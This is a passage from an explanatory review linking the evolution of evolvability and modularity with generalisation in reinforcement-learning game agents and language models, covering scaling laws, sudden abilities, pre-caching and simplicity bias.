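Living bacteria have evolved something like the genetic switches. In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, lineages survived only if they could keep evolving back and forth between two states, and some acquired a stretch of DNA that mutated unusually often. Evidence from other simulations is mixed. *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* used self-copying computer programs and found that changing environments raised mutation rates and also made mutations more likely to be useful. The second effect helped the programs readapt quickly when an earlier environment returned. In *The variability of evolvability*, the effect of a changing environment differed so much between pairs of environments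 that it could not be predicted from the pattern of change alone.

### Noise and connection costs

Modules can also evolve under a fixed goal. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) kept the goal the same but penalized connections, which use energy and space in a brain. Their neural networks were evolved to detect whether an eight-pixel "retina" showed a target pattern on both its left and right halves. After 25,000 generations, modularity on a standard scale was 0.42 with the penalty and 0.18 without it. The left and right inputs belonged to separate modules in 56% of runs with the penalty and in none without it.

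When the task changed to reporting a pattern on *either* half, networks that had evolved with the cost adapted in a median of 3 generations, compared with 65 for those evolved without it. The cost still applied after the change, so some of this speed may come from its effect on the new search rather than from the modules already present. Combining the cost with changing goals produced more modularity than the cost alone.

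Machine learning has long used similar penalties to prevent *overfitting*, in which a model fits the details of its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. *How evolution learns to generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2017) treats evolution as a similar kind of learning from examples. Past environments are the training examples, future environments are the test, and a population overfits when it can produce only the bodies that succeeded before.

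The researchers simulated a network of genes that raise or lower each other's activity until it settles into a pattern, which represents the adult body. They defined a family of eight insect-like bodies, each with a different combination of features such as wings and antennae. Selection favoured three of these bodies in turn. They then started the evolved network from random gene activity and recorded which bodies developed.

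| Conditions during evolution | Bodies the network produced |
|---|---|
| Target changes every 2 generations | one compromise that matched none of the three |
| Target changes every 4 million generations | only the first target |
| Target changes every 40,000 generations | all three targets and, less often, three new members of the family |
| Moderate rate, with random noise in the targets | new members somewhat more often, with one still missing |
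| Moderate rate, with a penalty on strong connections | much the same as with noise |
| Moderate rate, with a penalty that removes connections | all eight |

Changing the targets, however quickly or slowly, was not enough for the network to learn to produce the whole family without a further pressure. At a moderate rate of change, the network at first got better at producing both past and future targets. Later it kept improving on past targets but got worse on the rest, as is typical of overfitting. Noise delayed this decline, and the penalties prevented it.

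The two penalties differ in how they treat weak connections. If b is the strength of a connection and λ sets the size of the penalty, the usual forms are

L2 penalty = λ Σ b²  and  L1 penalty = λ Σ |b|

An L2 penalty pushes a connection toward zero less strongly as the connection weakens, so many weak connections remain. An L1 penalty pushes weak and strong connections equally, which drives unneeded ones to zero. This helps when the environment is made of independent parts, because removing the links between parts lets them combine freely. It would do harm where the parts depend on each other. Kouvaris and colleagues also found that a slightly excessive L1 penalty stopped the network from learning anything.

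Ferretti, Kardar and Murugan (2025), in *Learning to generalize in evolution through annealed population heterogeneity*, found a way for generalists to win while the overall environment stays the same. In their model, each individual lands in a randomly chosen local environment in every generation. They compare this to mini-batching, the common practice of calculating each training step from a small sample of the data. It makes a population fluctuate as if it had fewer members:

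N_eff ≈ N / (1 + V/f²)

Here N is the real population size, f is average fitness, and V is the variance in fitness between local environments. If fitness is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, then f is 1, V is 0.25, and a population of 128 fluctuates like one of about 102. Populations of specialists have a high V, so chance moves them away from specialism more easily than it moves generalists away from generalism. In the simulations, this favoured generalists even when specialists had slightly higher average fitness. The effect was clearest in populations of roughly a hundred.

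### Frank's argument about large networks

In June 2026 the biologist Steven Frank extended the comparison with machine learning in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*. He starts from the finding that very large neural networks often generalise better than smaller ones. As a network grows, its errors on new data first fall, then rise as it becomes just large enough to memorise the training data, then fall again. One explanation is that a very large network can fit the same data in many ways, and training tends to reach the simple, smooth fits.

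Frank argues that gene networks should follow the same curve. As the networks gained connections, lineages would have stopped accumulating narrow solutions one at a time and begun to evolve abilities that worked across whole classes of problems. He predicts that yeast should generalise more than bacteria, multicellular organisms more than yeast, and older gene circuits more than recent ones. The article contains no new data, so these predictions still need testing.

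Frank's argument assumes that evolution penalises complexity only weakly. But Clune and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that nervous systems have evolved to keep their wiring short, and the simulated gene network generalised fully only under a penalty that removed connections. Both could be right if evolution has many possible connections to choose from and keeps few of them. Frank also draws on machine learning theory that mostly concerns gradient-based training, and random mutation and selection may not have the same bias towards simple solutions.

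*Fitness and Overfitness* (2025) appears to contradict him. In its model, rapid environmental change favours simpler organisms. Complex ones can reach better solutions but take longer to find them, and by then the environment has changed. However, the model's environments have nothing in common, so a complex organism has no general solution to find.

In *Big Brains and Changing Environments* (2026), simulated agents evolved larger neural networks in stable environments, where energy was easier to get. Agents with this history later did better under unpredictable change than agents that had evolved only in changing environments. This result supports the possibility, left open by the study of bird brains, that large brains came first and helped lineages settle in variable places. It offers less support for the idea that variability itself made brains larger.

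### Game-playing agents from Procgen to AdA

From about 2018, researchers asked a similar question about single agents trained by reinforcement learning. An agent that practises one video game level can memorise a sequence of moves, so researchers used programs that generate new levels.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues introduced Procgen, a set of 16 such games, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of a game and tested them on new ones. Every agent got the same total practice, so those with more levels spent less time on each. Agents trained on few levels did well on those levels but poorly on new ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, adding more levels eventually improved scores on the training levels too.

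In earlier work on a single game, CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues had found that L2 penalties and added randomness also helped agents handle new levels. Both methods resemble the pressures in the simulated gene network. Both sets of experiments tested agents on new levels of a familiar game, which is a much smaller change than a new game.

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek, rewarding hiders for staying out of sight and seekers for finding them. Hiders learned to build shelters from movable boxes. Seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and hiders then learned to lock the ramps away. Neither team was directly rewarded for using boxes or ramps. Each team's progress created a new problem for the other, much as Humphrey had proposed for apes living in groups. An *automatic curriculum*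 is a sequence of tasks that arises or adjusts in this way, without a person arranging it.

The team then trained the agents further on five new tasks and compared them with agents starting from scratch and agents that had earlier been rewarded for exploring. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both groups on the three tasks that involved locking boxes or moving them to marked places. They did slightly worse than the agents rewarded for exploring at remembering how many objects they had seen. They also learned to build a shelter more slowly than agents starting from scratch, which is surprising because they had built shelters throughout their earlier training. The researchers suspected that the agents' skills were too entangled to adjust separately. Modules had solved this problem in the logic circuits.

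Google DeepMind's XLand varied the games themselves. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), a program generated three-dimensional worlds and combined simple conditions, such as being near a yellow sphere, into goals. Other players could have the same goals or opposing ones. A second program tested the proposed tasks and kept only those that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent. The final agents trained on about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds.

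DeepMind tested its XLand agents on games kept out of training, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. The agents scored on all but a few of the test tasks, and people could not do those few either. Scoring at all is a low standard, so further training on difficult new tasks gave a better comparison. About 30 minutes was often enough for the XLand agents to improve, while agents starting from scratch learned nothing.

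AdA, its 2023 successor, had to learn within each task. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* added hidden rules about what happens when objects touch, and gave the agent several attempts to discover and use them. Any improvement between attempts came from in-context learning, which relied on the agent's memory of earlier attempts. On held-out tasks, AdA improved within a handful of attempts, about as quickly as human players. It learned better from training tasks selected at the edge of its ability than from tasks drawn at random, and a richer pool of tasks also helped.

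### General game agents in 2025 and 2026

Newer agents usually start from a model pretrained on text and images, or learn from recordings of human play. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 (2025) builds on the company's Gemini model and follows spoken or written instructions in commercial 3D games. DeepMind reports that SIMA 2 completes about twice as many tasks as the first SIMA and can act in games it was not trained on. It can also practise in a new game without human demonstrations, while Gemini generates the tasks and scores the results. DeepMind acknowledges that SIMA 2 still struggles with long tasks and has a short memory.

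*NitroGen* (2026), from NVIDIA and university researchers, trained a model on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. This model and an untrained one of the same kind were then each trained on new games. The pretrained model's success rate was up to 52% higher in relative terms, a gain that would raise a score of 40% to about 61%. The gain measures how much training on the earlier games helped.

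ByteDance's Lumine (2025) learned from recordings of a single game, *Genshin Impact*, and then completed the five-hour first chapter of *Honkai: Star Rail* without further training. This shows that an agent can sometimes transfer to a new game without training on many games. It doesn't show that one game is enough to teach general play, because Lumine began with a pretrained vision and language model, and the two games come from the same developer and have similar menus, characters and quests.

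### Number of goals, shared structure and rate of change

The rate of change matters most when a learner faces one goal at a time. The learner loses whatever the current goal does not need if the goal changes too slowly, and settles on a compromise if it changes too fast. But generalists also evolved in Ferretti and colleagues' study when the overall environment stayed the same and individuals met different conditions during the same period. Procgen agents likewise trained on many levels during the same period. Mixing goals seems to give much of the benefit of switching between them, with less risk of forgetting.

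The number of goals needed varies widely. Two were enough for modular circuits and three for the simulated gene network, while Procgen agents could need thousands of levels. One likely reason is that some tasks offer more shortcuts than others. The researchers scored each circuit on all 16 possible inputs, so it could not get a perfect score by memorising a few. A game level offers many accidental clues, such as the background or the position of the first obstacle, and an agent may need to train on many levels before these stop being useful.

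Shared structure has the clearest experimental support because Parter and colleagues tested goals with and without it. A varied history helped only when new goals had the same structure as old ones. The large agent experiments had no equally clean control. XLand's test games used the same physics, objects and kinds of condition as its training games, so they are more like the new combinations that the circuits handled well than the random functions, where a varied history gave no advantage.

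## Word prediction and the abilities it produced, 2013 to 2023

Ordinary text already has the variety that the designers of Procgen and XLand had to build into their tasks. Between 2013 and 2020, researchers found that a network trained only to predict text picks up some of the abilities people used to write it. Training networks this way became the main route to general ability in AI. The models that established this approach are now obsolete, and developers have since added fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the first stage of training is still mostly word prediction.

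### Many tasks in one loss

The next-token loss is the average of −log p over all the tokens in a text. Suppose we sort the tokens by what a model has to do to predict them. The same loss is then

L = Σ f(k) · L(k)

where f(k) is the share of tokens that depend on task k, and L(k) is the average loss on those tokens. (Real tokens often depend on several tasks at once, so the sorting is a simplification.) One of the tasks is arithmetic. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, give the example of a text that breaks off after "2534 + 7261 =". To put a high probability on the right continuation, a model has to add. If a French sentence comes with its English version and the last English word is missing, the model has to translate. If a detective story stops just before the murderer's name, it has to work out who did it.

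A model can sometimes predict the last word of a detective story without working out who committed the crime. It may have memorized the story because it is famous, or learned that the butler is usually guilty. Memorization is less practical for addition, because there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and storing all their sums would take up a lot of a network's capacity while improving its predictions very little.

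A model can go from useless to reliable at a task with almost no change in its average loss. Suppose one token in 10,000 needs a particular skill, and learning it raises the probability of the right token from 1% to 90%. On those tokens, the loss falls from 4.61 to 0.11 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). Averaged over all tokens, the loss falls by 4.5 / 10,000 = 0.00045 nats. For a model with a loss of 2.9 nats, that is a drop of less than 0.02%, too small to notice on the training curve.

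Each skill therefore exerts a small, separate pressure on the weights. The simulated circuits were given their goals one at a time, but here all the pressures act together. Even this rare skill would be needed on about 50 of the half a million tokens in a training step. Common skills exert more pressure. A point of grammar that matters on one token in 100, and raises the right token's probability only from 20% to 30%, reduces the average loss per token by 0.004 nats, nine times as much as the rare skill does. So models tend to learn common skills first, although they may learn one late if it is hard or depends on other skills.

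### Word vectors and the sentiment unit

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues showed that a network trained to predict words learns useful *word vectors*, lists of numbers that represent words. Two years later Andrew Dai and Quoc Le trained networks first on raw text and then on a labelled task, and got better results than when they started from random weights. Other researchers trained a network on books to predict neighbouring sentences, hoping to use its representations for many tasks without further training. The network did fairly well, but worse than systems trained directly on each task.

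Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, suspected that earlier models did poorly partly because they were trained on novels and tested on product reviews. They instead trained a network to predict the next byte, roughly one character, in 82 million Amazon reviews, which took a month on four graphics processors. They then fitted a linear classifier to the activity of the network's 4,096 internal units, using film-review sentences that people had labelled as positive or negative. The classifier got 91.8% of new sentences right, compared with 90.2% for the previous best system, a combination of 30 models. It beat every earlier result even when fitted to only a few hundred labelled sentences.

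Radford and colleagues found that a single unit accounted for nearly all of the classifier's accuracy. On another set of film reviews, a cut-off on this unit alone gave 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. Holding the unit at a positive or negative value while the network wrote text generally produced reviews with the matching sentiment, so the network was using the unit to generate text. Sentiment was not part of the training objective, but it helps predict the next words because annoyed and happy customers tend to write different ones.

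The ability transferred poorly to other kinds of text. On Yelp reviews of businesses, accuracy rose by little more than one percentage point as the number of labelled examples grew ten-thousandfold. The final accuracy of 95.22% was slightly below that of a linear classifier using common words and phrases. The researchers pointed out that product reviews rarely discuss hospitality or atmosphere. The network also did poorly at judging how closely two descriptions of pictures were related, a task even further removed from product reviews.

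### GPT-2 and GPT-3

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained OpenAI's GPT-2 on web pages, without labelled examples, and tested it *zero-shot*, meaning with no training on the task. With 1.5 billion weights, it achieved the best result yet on seven of eight standard text collections used to compare language models. The researchers also plotted its scores on reading comprehension, translation, summarisation and factual questions against model size.

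They tried this because building a labelled dataset and an objective for every task would take too much work, whereas the web already contains demonstrations of many tasks, such as a quoted French phrase with its translation. GPT-2 still underfitted its training text, which suggested a bigger model would predict it better.

GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion weights. The main novelty in OpenAI's tests was putting solved examples in the prompt. The table combines results from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* with figures collected in *a survey on GPT-3* (2022). Translation scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

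| Task | No examples | Several examples | Best fine-tuned system at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3% | 71.2% | 68.0% |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 14.6% | 29.9% | 44.5% |
| French to English | 21.2 | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| English to French | 25.2 | 32.6 | 45.6 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 19.8% | 29.2% | – |
| Removing punctuation inserted between letters | 8.3% | 67.2% | – |
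| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.1% | 0.4% | – |

The punctuation task is the most interesting test of transfer. It turns "succession" into a string with a random mark or space after each letter. People have little reason to write such strings, though the researchers couldn't be sure that the training text contained none. GPT-3 also processes text as tokens that average about 0.7 of a word, so it needed some information about how tokens are spelled. The large gain from examples suggests in-context learning, which later work traced partly to the number of different tasks in the training data.

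The researchers also gave GPT-3 definitions of made-up words and asked it to use each in a sentence. When told that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, GPT-3 wrote "We screeghed at each other for several minutes", in which the past tense is plausible but the preposition "at" is slightly odd. The researchers published all the sentences from one sitting, but there were only five. On SAT analogy questions, GPT-3 scored 65.2% when given examples, compared with an average of 57% among college applicants, but it did little better than chance at deciding whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

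OpenAI had meant to remove test material from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left some of it in. The researchers rescored each benchmark using only questions with no detected overlap, and most scores hardly changed. The score on a set of pronoun puzzles dropped by 2.6%, and 132 of those puzzles were in the training text. The researchers left out four Wikipedia-based tests that had been used to evaluate GPT-2, because nearly all of that material was in GPT-3's training data.

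### How much data pretraining is worth

Scores like these show that pretraining helped, but it is hard to compare a gain in BLEU with a gain in trivia. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, found a common unit by asking how much training data the pretraining had replaced. They trained transformers on Python code from scratch, and trained others of the same sizes on English text first and then on Python. If a pretrained model reached some loss after 300,000 characters of Python, they looked up how many characters a model without pretraining needed to reach the same loss. The difference is the *effective data transferred*, D_T. When Python was scarce, it followed

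D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

where D_F is the number of Python characters used in fine-tuning and N is the number of weights, leaving out those for vocabulary and position. For English text to Python, the fit gave k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

Take a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python:

D_T = 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 19,000 × 9.7 × 774 ≈ 142 million characters

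By the formula, training on English was worth about 475 times as much Python as the model was trained on. Hernandez and colleagues read a ratio of roughly 1,000 off their graph for the same case, so the formula can be wrong by a factor of two even on their own data. With ten times as much Python, the formula's ratio falls to about 72, because the amount of Python that the English training is worth (D_T) grows much more slowly than the amount of Python in the training data (D_F).

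Making the model ten times larger helped about as much as fine-tuning on a hundred times more Python. Replacing half of the English with other programming languages left β at 0.38 but raised k to 210,000 and lowered α to 0.096. The researchers suggest that β depends on the network design and the target, while α measures how different the two kinds of data are. This is a guess, because Python was their only target.

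Any Python already in the English training text can explain only a minority of the larger models' performance on Python before fine-tuning. They did as well as if about 0.3% of that text had been Python. If it had been, adding another 0.3% should have doubled the effective amount of Python, but the effective amount went up 4.5 times.

Pretraining could also hurt performance. The smallest models, with about a million weights, performed better when trained from scratch on more than 100 million characters of Python than when first pretrained on English. Hernandez and colleagues called this *ossification*, a term that suggests the weights had become too rigid to adapt to the new data. They didn't try very hard to fix it by adjusting the training settings, and larger models may behave differently.

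They also extrapolated the formula to a model the size of GPT-3 and a single character of Python, which stood in for no examples. They estimated that pretraining was as useful as 370 million characters of Python, and that 300 characters of examples multiplied this figure by 2.8. That would help explain why a few examples in the prompt raised GPT-3's scores so much. But the extrapolation is very long, and it treats reading an example in the prompt as equivalent to training on it.

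A later formula allows for a limit to what pretraining can do. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fits the loss after p tokens of pretraining and f tokens of fine-tuning as

L = (A · p^−α + G) · f^−β + E

with its own values of α and β. E is the loss that no amount of data can remove. G is the *transfer gap*: it stays the same however long pretraining continues, and only fine-tuning data can reduce its effect. If G is large, collecting examples of the target task is a better use of money than more pretraining. The study used a single model with 2.8 billion weights, and other formulas might fit as well.

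### Skills ranked by how often they are useful

Across many studies, the part of the loss that training can still remove falls smoothly as model size or the amount of data grows, following a power law. Michaud and colleagues showed how learning many all-or-nothing skills could produce such a curve.

They assume that a model either has a skill or lacks it, and that it learns skills in order of how often they help. They call these skills *quanta*. Number them from the most common to the rarest, and suppose that the frequency of skill k is

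p(k) ∝ k^−(α+1)

With α = 0.4, the thousandth skill is about 630 times rarer than the tenth. If a token costs b nats when the model lacks the skill and a nats when it has it, a model with the first n skills has the loss

L(n) = a + (b − a) · Σ p(k) over k > n ≈ a + c · n^−α

for some constant c. The sum covers the skills the model hasn't learned yet, and for a power law that leftover sum is itself a power law in n. If every skill takes up the same number of weights, n is proportional to model size, so the loss above the floor falls as N^−α. If a skill instead needs some minimum number of training examples, rare skills need far more text, and the exponent for data is α/(α+1). For α = 0.4, doubling the model then removes 24% of the excess loss and doubling the data removes 18%.

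The researchers built 500 artificial tasks with these frequencies. Each task was to determine whether the number of 1s in three particular positions of a 100-bit string was odd or even. Small networks learned each task quite suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while their average loss fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can work on data built to suit it.

The theory is harder to test on language. Across six Pythia models, a family trained on about 300 billion tokens of text, loss fell as model size increased, with an exponent of 0.083, but a seventh, larger model didn't fit the curve. If the theory is right, skill frequencies in text should fall with rank to the power −1.083. Michaud and colleagues tried to check this by taking 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouping those that would change its weights in similar directions during training. Many groups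 made sense, including one for continuing a number sequence. Group sizes fell with rank to the power of about −1.24. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but also with quite a few others.

Later work has kept the basic picture but changed some details. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the skill model predicts the effect of size well but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training steps. A variant with different assumptions about learning time does better on this, but neither version works if frequency falls exactly in proportion to rank. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the skill model to the case where developers are running out of text. Repeating text adds no new rare skills, so the benefit of a bigger language model depends on how much distinct text is available for training.

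### The dispute over sudden abilities

GPT-3's ability to do arithmetic seemed to appear suddenly as the model grew. The version with 13 billion weights got about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions right and less than 10% of every other kind of arithmetic problem. The full model, 13 times larger, got 80.2% of three-digit additions right. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected cases like this, where an ability seems to be absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. If abilities do appear this way, it is hard to predict what a large model will do from tests on small ones.

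Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jump comes from how answers are scored. If a model gets each digit right with probability q, independently of the others, and only a perfect answer counts, its average score on d-digit answers is q^d.

| Each digit correct | Loss per digit (nats) | Five-digit answer correct | Ten-digit answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 3% | 0.1% |
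| 70% | 0.36 | 17% | 3% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 95% | 90% |

If successively larger models followed this table from top to bottom, a score that counted only fully correct ten-digit answers would barely change as accuracy per digit rose from 50% to 70%, and would then rise sharply. The score would improve steadily if it gave credit for each correct digit.

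OpenAI scored GPT-3's sums in this all-or-nothing way. If we assume that three-digit additions have three-digit answers and that errors in each digit are independent, a score below 10% means that the smaller model got less than about 46% of digits right, and 80.2% means that the full model got about 93% right. The eightfold jump in score is then closer to a doubling in the share of correct digits. This correction is rough because carrying links the digits, but it suggests that scoring explains a good deal of the jump and that a large, real improvement remains. Strict scoring doesn't always produce a jump, since GPT-3's word-unscrambling scores mostly rose smoothly with size even though the model had to produce the whole word.

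Even if accuracy on individual digits improves smoothly, as the reply argues, people who use a calculator want the whole answer, so the strict score is the one that matters to them. Some learning may also be abrupt on any measure. In the 500 artificial tasks, the loss on each task dropped suddenly, even though loss gives partial credit. In the Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues found some tokens whose loss fell sharply at one model size, but for most tokens it fell at several sizes. They had only one training run per size, so even the sharp drops could be noise, and they concede that a smooth process might explain the data more simply than many hidden jumps.

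Their theory suggests a way to reconcile the two sides. Scores would rise suddenly on a benchmark that relies on one skill, or on several of similar rarity, and gradually on one that draws on both common and rare skills. Researchers should then be able to forecast an ability from how often it would help to predict the training text. But they would need to know which skills make up the ability, and the method for finding them is still crude.

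### Features that don't help with the next token

The skills described so far are learned because they help predict some token. But transformers also compute things that don't affect their prediction of the next token. For example, a model processing a story may keep track of who has the key long before the key matters.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, traced where the training signal for such features comes from. At each position in a text, a transformer computes a set of internal values, and later positions can read them. This gives three ways for a feature to develop:

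- In *direct learning*, the feature helps to predict the next token, so the loss on that token strengthens it.
- In *pre-caching*, the feature helps to predict a later token. The gradient from the later token's loss flows back to the position where the network computed it.
- In *circuit sharing*, the feature is useful at other positions. The network applies the same weights everywhere, so it computes the feature here as well.

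The loss covers the whole text, so a feature that is useless for the next token may still lower the objective.

To test this, the researchers blocked some of the routes during training. In one artificial task, the first half of each sequence was random, and the second half consisted of whichever tokens had most often followed the letter A in the first half. Noting that the previous token was an A doesn't help a network predict the next token in the first half, which is random, but it does help with the second half. Two-layer networks trained without pre-caching never learned the task.

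Rofin and colleagues then trained a transformer on move lists from the board game Othello to predict legal moves. As in earlier studies, simple linear classifiers could read the board state from the model's internal values. They were more accurate on squares that affected which moves were legal next than on squares that didn't. For the irrelevant squares, the direct contribution was indistinguishable from zero, but the contributions from pre-caching and circuit sharing were both positive. This fits reports that such networks confuse different boards that have the same legal moves.

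On simple children's stories, small models trained without pre-caching ended with a loss of 3.29, compared with 2.53 for normal models. They typically gave the right word a probability of about 3.7%, compared with 8% for normal models. Both kinds represented parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well, so basic syntax doesn't seem to need pre-caching. In the normal models, pre-caching contributed to a feature that tracked how far into the story a passage came.

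Retraining a large model for this purpose would cost too much. Rofin and colleagues instead switched off individual features in the finished version of Google's Gemma 2 with two billion weights, and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on later ones. Features that mattered mostly for one or the other were unusually likely to concern code or other formal text. Surprisingly, those that mattered mostly for later tokens were less useful than others to a simple linear predictor of words several places ahead. The researchers take this as evidence that such predictions work because nearby words depend on similar features, and that they don't require planning. But the method only measures how the finished model uses its features, which may differ from how it learned them.

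### What accurate prediction guarantees

Experiments can show that prediction helped with one task after another, but they don't establish that it had to. Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, tries to prove what follows if a model predicts well. The starting point is the usual last step of a language model, which gives token v in context X the probability

p(v | X) ∝ exp(E(v) · Θ(X))

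Here E(v) is a vector for the token and Θ(X) is a vector for the context. The more closely the two vectors align, the more probable the token is.

Wang proves that if predictions are accurate enough, tokens that occur in similar contexts must have vectors that lie close together, and tokens from different contexts must have vectors further apart. "Tuesday" should end up near "Wednesday", even though no one has labelled either as a day. The bound has an error term, √(ε/p), where ε is the prediction error and p is the frequency of the rarer token. If ε is one in a million, the term is 0.03 for a token that makes up a thousandth of the text and 0.32 for one that makes up a hundred-thousandth. The distance being bounded is at most 1, so an error term of 0.32 makes the guarantee much weaker for rare tokens. In a simulation with 16 groups of tokens, the distances between groups had a rank correlation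 of 0.79 with the differences between their contexts.

A second result is that a good predictor can narrow the choices in later training. It puts most of its probability on the few tokens that make sense in a context, so further training can choose among k plausible tokens instead of all d in the vocabulary. This shrinks a term in the bound on that training's losses from about log d to log k. With 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary and 20 plausible ones, the term falls from 10.8 to 3.0.

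The third result comes close to describing the sentiment unit. When someone fits a linear classifier to a pretrained model, its avoidable error has two parts. One comes from having few labelled examples and shrinks as they add more. The other depends on how well pretraining arranged the contexts, and more labels don't reduce it. The Amazon network showed this pattern on Yelp, where a few labels brought it close to its best accuracy and thousands more added little.

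These guarantees hold only under certain conditions. The classification result assumes that the labels are compatible with how prediction arranges contexts, which is close to assuming that word prediction helps with the task. The theory also mostly treats training text as unlimited. Because ε is an average, a model can have a very low ε and still do badly on rare kinds of text.

Scores after pretraining predict scores after fine-tuning better for some tasks than for others. In the models that Fan and colleagues trained, the two correlated above 0.5 on average for science and common-sense questions. The correlation was below 0.3 for judging whether a word keeps its meaning across two sentences, a task GPT-3 had also failed. In the smaller models, it was −0.34 on one test of whether a sentence follows from another, but with only nine mixtures of pretraining text to compare, a correlation of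 that size could easily be chance. A mixture that improved one benchmark in the smaller models often worsened others of the same type, whereas in models with a billion weights, related benchmarks more often improved together.

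## Why training sometimes finds a general rule instead of memorising, 2017 to 2026

A network that has memorised its training sums can have the same loss on them as one that has learned to add, so the loss alone doesn't explain why training sometimes produces a method that works on new cases.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) that a network can fit its training data perfectly without generalising. They trained an image classifier with about 1.6 million weights on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Then they gave every training photograph a random label and trained another network of the same kind. Both networks matched the labels on 100% of their training images. On new images, the network trained on true labels scored 85.75% and the one trained on random labels scored 9.78%, which is about chance.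 Using random labels increased training time by only a small factor.

An explanation based only on the network's size, or on the range of functions it can represent, applies equally to both runs. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that this range isn't simple, yet the network generalises well. The standard methods for preventing overfitting don't explain much of the difference either. Turning on two of them raised accuracy on new images by only about three points, to 89.05%. So which solution training finds, among those that fit the data, must depend on inductive bias. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) recounts Tom Mitchell's 1980 argument that a learner without such a bias can do no better than memorise.

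### Simple functions come from more settings of the weights

Many settings of a network's weights produce the same function. If some functions come from far more settings than others, a search through the weights is more likely to find those functions. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) tested whether the functions that come from the most settings are also the simple ones.

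The researchers used a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 2^7 = 128 possible inputs, and so 2^128 possible functions, or about 3.4 × 10^38. They drew the weights at random up to ten billion times, without training, and recorded which function each draw produced. Some functions appeared repeatedly, though ten billion draws would almost certainly contain no repeats if all functions were equally likely. The frequencies fit a curve on which the r-th most common function has a probability of 1/(88.7 × r), so the most common one would account for about 1.1% of draws. The common functions were also simple, in that a compression algorithm could greatly shorten their lists of 128 outputs.

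This is a *simplicity bias*. The researchers expected it because of a general result about maps from inputs to outputs, which gives the bound

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the chance that random weights produce the function f, and K(f) approximates the length of the shortest program that computes f. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. The upper limit on a function's probability falls exponentially as the function gets more complex. If a is 1, ten extra bits of complexity lower that limit about a thousandfold. Valle Pérez and colleagues point out that the bound shows what form a bias would take but doesn't prove that one exists. The evidence for the bias is the sampling, which they repeated on a larger image network.

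Applying this to trained networks also requires assuming that, among the functions that fit the data, training finds each one with a probability roughly proportional to how much of the weight space it takes up. Valle Pérez and colleagues call this assumption informal. It is supported by the finding that networks trained by quite different methods generalise about equally well, so the path training takes through the weights may matter less than how much space each function takes up.

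The bias helps only when the right answer is simple. When the researchers trained the small network on complex functions, it generalised badly.

### The length of a rule and the length of a list

Addition modulo 113 wraps round at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs to add. Each has one of 113 possible answers, so recording an answer takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.82 bits, and a complete list takes about 87,000 bits. The expression (a+b)%113 computes every answer and is nine characters long, or 72 bits in ordinary text encoding.

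The *minimum description length* principle is to choose the model with the smallest total of two lengths, that of the model itself and that of the data once the model has done what it can to predict them. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, connects length to performance on new cases through a bound that is decades old. If a rule takes K bits to write down and makes no mistakes on n training examples, then with probability 1 − δ its overall error rate is at most

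√[(K · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Suppose we train on 30% of the pairs, which is 3,830 examples, and want 95% confidence. If we allow 100 bits for the rule, its error rate is at most 9.7%. A list of the 3,830 training answers takes about 26,000 bits, and the formula then gives a limit of 154%, which guarantees nothing because no error rate can exceed 100%. These figures only illustrate the argument, since a network's weights take far more than 100 bits even when it has learned the rule. More data may help because each extra example makes the list 6.82 bits longer but leaves the rule the same length.

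Wilson argues that a *soft* preference for short descriptions, one that makes complex solutions costly without forbidding them, is enough to explain the random-label result. He reproduces that result with a polynomial whose highest power is x^150. Its loss is

loss = misfit to the data + Σ γ^j · w_j²

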